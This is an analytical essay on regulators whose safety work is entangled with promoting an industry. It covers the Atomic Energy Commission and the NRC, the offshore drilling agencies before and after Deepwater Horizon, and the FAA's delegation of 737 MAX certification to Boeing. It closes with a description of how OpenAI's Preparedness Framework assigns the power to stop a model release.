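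Commissioners at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) needed reactors to show for their programme, although they earned no success fee. Many members of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC thought private industry was moving too slowly. In 1956 Congress narrowly defeated a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants itself. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby had warned that the great hazard was unnecessary regulation, which could kill the industry at birth.

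### The breeder reactor permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was much less familiar than those of the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The advisory committee told the commissioners that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without danger to the public, and doubted that the company could settle the questions on schedule.

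In June, while the AEC was still evaluating the permit application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisory committee's doubts the next day. The AEC refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress only in confidence.

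The AEC's own staff were more optimistic, because the company had agreed to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do". He said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important programme, and that he thought the chances of resolving the questions were very good.

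The condition gave the AEC a second chance to refuse, since the company still needed an operating licence. But by then the company would have built the reactor, and a refusal would have been far more expensive. The reactor opened, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked some of its coolant. Part of the fuel melted, but no one was injured. The accident doesn't show that waiting in 1956 would have exposed that fault.

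After the permit, Congress considered splitting the AEC. Committee staff advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit good people. In 1957 Congress instead made the advisory committee a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on licensing cases, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill provided government accident insurance for reactor owners, which it badly wanted.

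### How the AEC lost public trust

In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission put its regulators under a separate director. Two years later it moved them to a different site, but the same commissioners still ran both regulation and promotion.

A series of disputes then damaged the agency. One concerned emergency core cooling, the system meant to flood a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. After small-scale tests of such a system failed, the AEC rushed out interim criteria in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. It hoped to avoid a public debate that could slow orders for new plants. The criteria provoked so many objections, including some from scientists in the AEC's own laboratories, that it held hearings for 135 days. The interim criteria were not far wrong, since the final rule made only small but important changes to them, but the AEC's haste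 had made people doubt them.

The AEC also refused to regulate the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers and lakes, arguing that the law covered only radiation. The courts agreed. But the AEC then opposed bills that would have given it this power, unless fossil fuel plants faced the same rules, because it feared that nuclear power would lose business. A regulator with no stake in nuclear power would have had less reason to object.

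In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had made "a mockery" of a new law requiring agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had planned to rely largely on other agencies' assessments, mainly because it feared delays in licensing plants.

The AEC had a better case on radiation limits. Two scientists at a laboratory it funded estimated that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it, and later raised the estimate to 32,000. Most radiation experts agreed with the AEC that the real risk was far smaller. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold, but many critics doubted it would enforce the new limits. A dual mandate can therefore do harm even when it hasn't distorted a decision, because the public can't easily tell whether it has.

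James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal the court's ruling. In October he told industry groups not to expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles. He changed the agency's policy but not its structure, and he regained only some of the lost trust.

### The 1974 law

The energy crisis gave Congress another reason to reorganise. President Nixon wanted one agency to develop new energy sources, with the AEC's laboratories at its core, which left open where to put the AEC's regulators. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), described the regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". The division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff and received 14% of the AEC's spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors, up from 3.8% in 1969.

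These figures are weaker evidence of neglect than the committee suggested. Development costs more than inspection, and the regulatory budget had grown from $9 million to $54 million in five years. The budget per plant, counting plants that were running, under construction or planned, had risen about two and a half times before adjusting for inflation.

The original bill had a more serious problem. It would have left the new regulator to rely on the development agency's researchers or outside contractors for safety research. The committee gave the regulator its own research staff so that it would not have to judge reactors on evidence from the people promoting them.

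President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration opened on 19 January 1975. The development agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. (Congress waited until 1996 to remove a similar promotional duty from the aviation regulator.)

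The split did not quickly change how the regulators worked. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

### The reformers' case against the NRC

The more common complaint now is that the NRC is too restrictive. In the preamble to his May 2025 order on reforming the NRC, President Trump said that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two had entered commercial operation since, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). When regulation stopped a utility from building a reactor, more power came from coal or gas, which added to air pollution and carbon emissions.

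The NRC resembles the approver in the earlier worked example who takes the blame only for bad approvals. It has to answer for a reactor that melts down, but not for one that a utility gave up on. It also rarely needs to refuse an application, because the developer pays interest and staff costs throughout the review and may withdraw if it takes years.

Trump's order also blamed the NRC's hourly fees, which applicants pay for the time staff spend on reviews. The White House suggested that the fees and long timelines were meant to raise money while holding back nuclear power. An hourly fee does reward slow reviews, much as a success fee rewards quick approvals, but NRC reviewers earn salaries, so any incentive to delay would have to come through the agency's budget. The fee can be criticized as badly designed without assuming bad faith.

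The figure of two reactors exaggerates the NRC's part in the decline. Utilities cancelled many reactors in the late 1970s and 1980s as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Cheap gas later made nuclear plants hard to finance, and the owners of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed it for economic reasons. Its current owner, Constellation, wants to reopen it. The company's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, still called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem and complained that companies were answering "silly questions", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. He has an interest in faster approvals, but he also knows which questions the NRC asks.

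### A new mission and new deadlines

Before Trump acted, Congress passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act lowered the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The statement that the NRC adopted in January 2025 still begins with public health and safety, but commits the agency to protecting them by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. An agency can work efficiently and still refuse bad applications, but a duty to enable deployment is closer to promotion.

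Trump's order of 23 May 2025 went further. It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, and set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for those on keeping existing reactors running. It pressed the NRC to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It also told the agency to replace two principles of radiation protection: that any dose carries some risk in proportion to its size, and that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can.

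A deadline can reduce delay without favouring approval, if the regulator can still refuse when time runs out. The goal of 400 gigawatts of capacity does favour approval, because only approvals help to meet it. When reporters asked the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, whether the agency was on track for that goal, he answered as a regulator without a promotional duty would, declining to forecast and saying only that the licensing rules would be ready when companies applied.

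The commissioners' jobs have become less secure. The White House said the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners, but three weeks later Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat. Nieh became a commissioner that December, and Trump made him chairman in January 2026. Hanson's dismissal showed the remaining commissioners that the president could dismiss them too, even though the 1974 law had not changed.

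In the order's first year, the NRC issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. It approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant and renewed 18 operating licences, one of them in under a year. In March 2026 it finished new rules for advanced reactors, about 21 months before the deadline Congress had set. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the final version dropped a requirement to keep the public's exposure as low as reasonably achievable and refers to the general radiation standards instead. The NRC's speed could mean that it used to waste time or that it now checks less, and it will probably take years of operation to tell which.

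### Old safeguards under the new rules

Several of the rules that the NRC finished in late 2026 affect safeguards that Congress created after the AEC's troubles.

In November the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of the advisory committee whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956. The committee would conduct only the reviews that the law requires and those of new or noteworthy safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and it would lose the right to propose new rules and get a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC expects to save less than $400,000 a year, so the argument for the rule depends mainly on faster reviews and better use of experts. The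 committee's chairman supported the change, and the commissioners can still ask for a particular review.

Public hearings will have strict timetables, usually 12 or 18 months for the more complex cases. NRC staff will no longer have to compile a file of documents for the parties. But the NRC dropped plans to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers and to make objectors argue the substance of their case before they were admitted to a hearing, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

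A third rule, which the NRC completed in October, lets companies support their applications with test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy or Department of Defense. The Department of Energy took over the AEC's promotional work, so the NRC can now base licensing decisions partly on the promoter's evidence, which is close to what the Senate committee tried to avoid in 1974. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that military or energy officials' tests would replace independent civilian oversight. In response, the NRC added wording confirming that its safety standards had not changed and said it would still review every application independently.

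Reusing data from a sound test makes sense because repeating an expensive test adds little, but the NRC needs experienced staff to spot unsound tests. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Trump's other orders also let the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise some reactors on federal land, with no direct role for the NRC.

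### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to manage oil, gas and other minerals under federal waters. MMS decided which areas of seabed to lease to companies, collected their payments, and approved and inspected their drilling.

Of these jobs, leasing and safety were the closest together. Both belonged to the offshore division, most of whose staff worked on the Gulf of Mexico. The revenue staff worked mainly from Colorado in their own division, and accepted some royalties as oil, which they then sold, instead of cash. The two divisions shared only the agency's top managers.

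In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with company employees, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). The misconduct centred on the Colorado staff who sold the royalty oil. It showed that the agency was far too close to the industry, but not that concern for revenue had weakened a safety inspection.

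On 20 April 2010 a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was using in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. Within a month of the blowout, before any investigation had finished, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), arguing that its missions conflicted.

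The national commission that President Obama appointed reported in January 2011. It traced the blowout to management failures at BP and its contractors, but it also concluded that income from leasing had given MMS a built-in reason to favour drilling, and that the agency's budget and expertise had not kept up as companies moved into deeper water. The NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental group that opposes the merger, emphasises the commission's finding that keeping leasing and safety together created dangerous conflicts of interest.

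The department separated revenue first, then divided the rest in October 2011:

| Body | Job | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Collects royalties and other payments | Still separate, under a different assistant secretary |
| Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) | Leases the seabed, estimates resources, reviews environmental effects | Merged |
| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | Inspects rigs, enforces safety and environmental rules | Merged |

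### Whether safety work improved

Separating safety regulation from leasing did not quickly produce a stronger regulator. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BSEE had made limited progress in fixing long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. The bureau still relied on some procedures from before the disaster.

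The accident record is weak evidence that the split made drilling safer. American waters have had no blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon since 2010, but only one occurred in the 28 years of MMS. If the risk had stayed at one every 28 years, the chance of none in the next 15 would still have been about 59%. Interior also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers (the valves that seal a well in an emergency) and required companies to adopt safety management systems. Any improvement could be due more to these rules than to the new structure.

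### The 2026 merger

The Interior Department announced on 3 April 2026 that it would reunite BOEM and BSEE as the Marine Minerals Administration. Trump had tried something similar in his first term. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July, two days after senior Democrats asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

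In the Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems for staff with much the same mission. Safety rules would stay in force. He kept revenue collection separate to avoid future conflicts of interest. On conflicts between leasing and safety, he pointed out that reviews of Deepwater Horizon had mainly blamed the companies, not the organisation of MMS.

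That last argument is weak. A safety regulator exists to catch companies' mistakes, so those mistakes are little evidence of whether MMS could do its job. Burgum also recombined leasing and safety, which had shared a division at MMS, and kept apart revenue and safety, which had already been in separate divisions.

The case for coordination is stronger. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, says that having two agencies administer one law causes delays and inconsistencies. According to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe said that officials had discussed reuniting the bureaus since 2011 and that the merger didn't result from oil industry pressure. But the bureaus already shared locations in New Orleans, California and Alaska, so the merger may improve coordination less than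 its supporters hope.

The merger coincides with a requirement from Congress to hold 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades, according to Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. Burgum's order also cites the administration's goal of "energy dominance". The merged agency's director will therefore have a fixed number of sales to complete, while good safety work is much harder to measure. The two bureaus made about 12,000 inspections in 2025, but that total reveals little about how thorough they were.

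Burgum could do all this without Congress because the 2010 and 2011 split was made by a secretary's order, which a later secretary could replace. The NRC's separation from the promoters of nuclear power is set by statute, so Trump has had to work through appointments, deadlines and the NRC's own rules. A later president could reverse many of those changes too.

### Carrigan's objection

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, many commentators blamed the failures on regulators having other duties. Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail*, challenges that explanation and argues that keeping such duties together can sometimes be better. In his formal model, *Clarity or collaboration*, conflicting duties are still a disadvantage.

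One of Carrigan's examples is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which also supervises large banks. He recounts that supporters of this arrangement argued that close contact with banks helped the Fed set monetary policy and judge when to lend in a crisis. Opponents pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision.

Looking only at disasters also skews the evidence. After an accident, investigators look for faults in the regulator, and a dual mandate is easy to find. They seldom examine agencies with dual mandates that had no accident, and they may not blame the structure when a single-purpose regulator fails, as the NRC did at Three Mile Island.

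MMS fits Carrigan's argument fairly well. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports on a seminar where Carrigan doubted that separating revenue from regulation would have reduced the risk of the spill. The distance between the two divisions supports him. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post on the spill, offers another explanation, that MMS issued permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same politicians. A shortage of money and skills could also explain much of the failure, and BSEE inherited that shortage. The case that leasing weakened safety work inside the offshore division is better, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial.

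The AEC is a much harder case for him. Its safety advisers had objected to the breeder permit, and Vance openly argued against waiting because delay would harm the programme. A commission with no reactor programme would not have had that reason, though it would still have felt pressure to beat the Soviet Union. The emergency cooling dispute followed the same pattern 15 years later under different commissioners, which makes it hard to attribute the permit to Strauss's character.

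The difference may be who had the final say. At the AEC, the same five people were responsible for the industry's growth and for deciding whether to approve each reactor, so moving the regulators to another building could not remove the conflict. The Marine Minerals Administration will similarly make one director responsible for both leasing and safety. Burgum's order gives the director nine months to set out clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, but it doesn't require that safety staff be able to stop a project without the director's consent.

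## Boeing and the FAA: approval staff employed by the applicant

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and until 1996 it was also responsible for promoting it. That year, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board, Congress removed promotion from the FAA's duties and made safety its highest priority. Congress kept the FAA as a single agency, although it had split the Atomic Energy Commission in two, and the FAA kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aviation. The FAA also continued to use manufacturers' employees to check whether new aircraft met its standards.

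Under delegated approval, the applicant's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this role when the company developed the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

### Why the FAA delegates

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for an aircraft's design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets each safety standard, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under delegated approval, some Boeing employees prepare the evidence and others judge it for the FAA.

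The fullest account of how this worked on the 737 MAX is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing heavily on Boeing's internal emails. According to the report, the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years because it has too few staff to check everything, and regulators in other countries also delegate. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

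The FAA intended to delegate routine, well-understood work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. To do this, it has to recognise which parts of a design are new or critical, but much of its information about the design comes from the manufacturer.

### Whom the approvers worked for

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which it had fully introduced by 2009. Under this programme the FAA authorises a company, which runs a unit of approvers. Boeing calls its approvers authorized representatives.

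| | Individual engineers | Boeing's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who paid them | Their employer, or clients if they were consultants | Boeing |
| Whom they took questions to | A contact at the FAA | Boeing managers and advisers, who dealt with the FAA |

Who paid the approvers hardly changed, since many of the earlier ones had also worked for manufacturers. But Boeing now controlled who got the job, and the approvers lost their regular contact with the regulator. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier approvers knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

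The FAA wanted the extra layer of managers because Boeing's representatives were sending the agency's experts too many questions. An international review that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that the layer kept representatives from raising concerns freely. They could contact the FAA directly only on narrow technical points.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, six of them senior, or about one engineer for every 62 representatives. These engineers also had their own certification work. The same review found two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

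The FAA knew before the crashes that some approval staff were taking Boeing's side. In a December 2015 settlement covering 13 enforcement cases, it required Boeing to stop the two most senior people in the approval unit from advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms.

### What Boeing wanted from the certification

Airbus was selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its competing jet, and Boeing was in a hurry to respond. Boeing created the 737 MAX by updating the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

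Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. Teal told the committee's staff that this was a design objective. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million, compared with a maximum of $36 million under the 2015 settlement.

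The Southwest clause was similar to a success fee, except that the money depended on the FAA's decision about pilot training. There is no evidence that it affected any representative's pay, but it gave all the programme's managers a reason to avoid features that might lead the FAA to ask for more training. In 2013, for example, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a second, computed measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training.

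### How the FAA missed the danger of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position on the wing, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

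The FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. It at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own staff, but later delegated those to Boeing too.

The committee found that Boeing's representatives knew of several warning signs that never reached the FAA, or reached only part of it:

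| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, although at least four representatives knew of the result |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A representative concurs | No evidence that the representative told the FAA |
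| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that gives MCAS more power at low speeds | Some FAA flight-test staff know, but the offices overseeing Boeing and pilot training don't |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | Nothing from the representative |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that an alert for disagreeing sensors doesn't work on most MAX aircraft. A representative agrees to delay the fix until 2020 | Nothing until after the first crash |

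Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the 2012 test should have cast doubt on the whole design. Boeing said it had no duty to share the result, and the committee accepted that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. Boeing also disputed the committee's account of the 2013 meeting, saying its staff had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But according to the meeting record, they would use the name internally and describe MCAS to outsiders as part of the existing system.

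Hours after managers approved the redesign in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Teal, who approved the redesign, said he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also faulted the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to an existing model. The case is more troubling for delegated approval because what Boeing's approval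 staff knew could stay inside the company without anyone breaking the procedure.

### How much pressure the approvers felt

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee got these figures from a whistleblower.

The percentages cover only the representatives who replied, so they can't be applied to all 1,500. People under pressure may have been keener to answer, or more afraid to. The committee's staff also describe the 39% inconsistently, in one place as representatives who had experienced undue pressure and in another as those who perceived "potential" undue pressure, which could be much milder. Teal and the programme's general manager both knew about the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a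 significant issue.

Even so, it is a bad sign that 29% of those who answered feared the consequences of reporting pressure on themselves, because the FAA relied on these people to tell it when something was wrong.

The survey doesn't show that pressure caused any of the silences over MCAS, and the 2016 emails suggest a more ordinary explanation. The representative raised the right concerns, colleagues explained them away, and Boeing made minor adjustments after concluding that the system violated no requirement. The rules required the representative to check compliance, not to report concerns, so the matter ended there. An approver with no fear of the company might have done the same, although one with a regular contact at the FAA might have mentioned the concerns.

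FAA staff felt pressure too. A contractor surveyed the agency's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 of 7,147 people (about 25%) answered. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure, for instance from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Some said that companies kept going up the chain of command until they got the answer they wanted. The committee identified two cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787.

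FAA managers earned nothing from Boeing's sales, and Congress had removed promoting aviation from the agency's duties more than 20 years earlier. A regulator can evidently still think like a promoter after losing the legal duty to be one, as the investigators of Three Mile Island found at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegated approval but changed the terms for the approvers:

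- Appointment: from 2022, companies that design aircraft could add people to their approval units only with the FAA's consent.
- Contact with the regulator: companies could no longer stop approvers from speaking directly to FAA staff. The FAA also had to assign its own specialists to advise approvers and monitor their work.
- Interference: supervisors at makers of large aircraft who harassed or threatened approvers to influence their decisions could face civil penalties. The definition of interference also covered giving approvers other duties that conflicted with their work for the FAA.
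- Limits on delegation: the FAA had to review a company's assumptions about how pilots would react before it delegated findings on critical design features.

The last of these deals directly with the 10-second test. The right to speak to the FAA restores much of what the approvers lost under the 2005 programme. But the law left them on the company's payroll, so Boeing still decided their raises and promotions. A ban on threats also does little to stop colleagues from politely talking someone out of a concern.

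The Inspector General's audit, published two months later, found that the FAA had not yet put thorough oversight of Boeing's approvers in place and was still short of engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The auditors concluded that "much work remains", as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The new rules had barely begun, so the audit describes the problem the law had to solve but can't show whether the law worked.

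An expert panel that Congress required under the law provided a better test of the law in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against approvers through their salaries and furlough ranking.

### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal. The board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated lapses of this kind.

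Unlike MCAS, the accident was a failure in building an aircraft, so it provides little evidence of whether the 2020 law improved design approval. The FAA responded to the accident by limiting Boeing's MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

### What authority the FAA took back and returned

The FAA never withdrew Boeing's delegated authority as a whole. It took back one task, issuing airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, as View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, explains:

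| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft |
| February 2022 | It does the same for the 787, after production defects |
| August 2023 | FAA officials try to give the task back |
| January 2024 | The door-plug accident halts that attempt |
| May 2025 | The FAA renews Boeing's general authority for three years |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates in alternate weeks |
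| July 2026 | Boeing resumes issuing all certificates for both models |

The 2023 attempt was poorly justified. According to the blog, the Inspector General found that officials used no objective criteria, that problems with 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections.

The FAA had more evidence for its 2026 decision. It announced that over eight months production quality had been comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). If Boeing's approvers had been lenient, they would probably have found fewer defects in the weeks they issued certificates than the FAA's inspectors found in theirs.

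But this comparison is weaker than the one in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings without warning the plants. Boeing and the FAA inspected different aircraft, and Boeing knew in advance which weeks the FAA would issue the certificates. Boeing's approvers also knew that the FAA would compare the results, and the company badly wanted its authority back. Eight months of good behaviour under those conditions may not predict what happens when Boeing issues every certificate. The FAA will continue its inspections and audits, but it has stopped comparing its own results with Boeing's. It could have continued with little extra work by issuing the certificates itself in a few randomly chosen weeks each year.

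None of this restored Boeing's authority over design, because the FAA had not taken it away. Boeing's unit can't approve the MAX 7 or MAX 10 designs by itself.

### The case for delegated approval

There is a strong practical argument for delegation. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 approvers with full-time government engineers would require the FAA to have nearly five times as many certification engineers, and most of the qualified recruits would have to come from manufacturers. An outsider would also take years to learn what a Boeing engineer already knows about a flight-control system.

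The MCAS evidence supports the claim about expertise. In 2015 one of Boeing's representatives asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and concerns raised in June 2016 anticipated what happened in both crashes. An FAA office with two technical staff per programme might well have missed these points. Delegation gave the job to people who could see the problem, but Boeing and the FAA organised it in a way that kept their concerns inside the company. The FAA could fix that without hiring 1,500 engineers, and the 2020 law partly fixed it.

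A shortage of staff is a weaker excuse for the tasks the FAA handed over late in the certification. The FAA had first chosen to review the MCAS safety documents itself, which suggests that somebody there thought they mattered, but it later handed that review over. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, aviation unions had warned that checking a company's approvals afterwards was unlikely to catch unsafe features.

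Defenders also cite the safety record of American airlines, which is remarkable but is poor evidence for the programme that began in 2005. The airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. Most of the aircraft on those flights had designs that the FAA had approved earlier, when it still chose the approvers itself. The record also leaves out the two MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Regulators grounded both models that the committee examined under the newer programme, the 737 MAX and, after battery fires in 2013, the 787. The committee accepted that delegation did not cause all of either aircraft's problems.

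The door plug failure is a difficult case for critics of delegation, because the FAA was issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself when Boeing built the Alaska Airlines aircraft in 2023. The final approval came from a government inspector who was not paid by Boeing or bound to its schedule. The inspector presumably couldn't see the missing bolts behind the cabin wall, and the factory had no record that anyone had opened the door plug.

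## OpenAI: who can stop a model release

No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it, whereas the FAA had to certify the 737 MAX even though Boeing's staff did most of the checking. At OpenAI, the people who test a model, the people who advise on it and the person who decides whether to release it all work for the company. The only outsiders involved are on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI.

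OpenAI's release rules are in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. It sets out which risks the company tests for and what must be in place before it trains a model further or releases it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers back to the 2025 text for how the company makes release decisions.

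### From test results to a decision

The Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

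A new model goes through four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and sometimes commission deeper studies from experts or outside testers. They report on what the model can do and on the safeguards they plan.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the reports. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then sends management a recommendation.
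3. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

| Who | Role | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Report results | None |
| Safety Advisory Group | Advises | None |
| Chief executive or designee | Decides | Yes |
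| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees | Can delay or halt it |
| Foundation's board | Oversees | Can reverse the decision |

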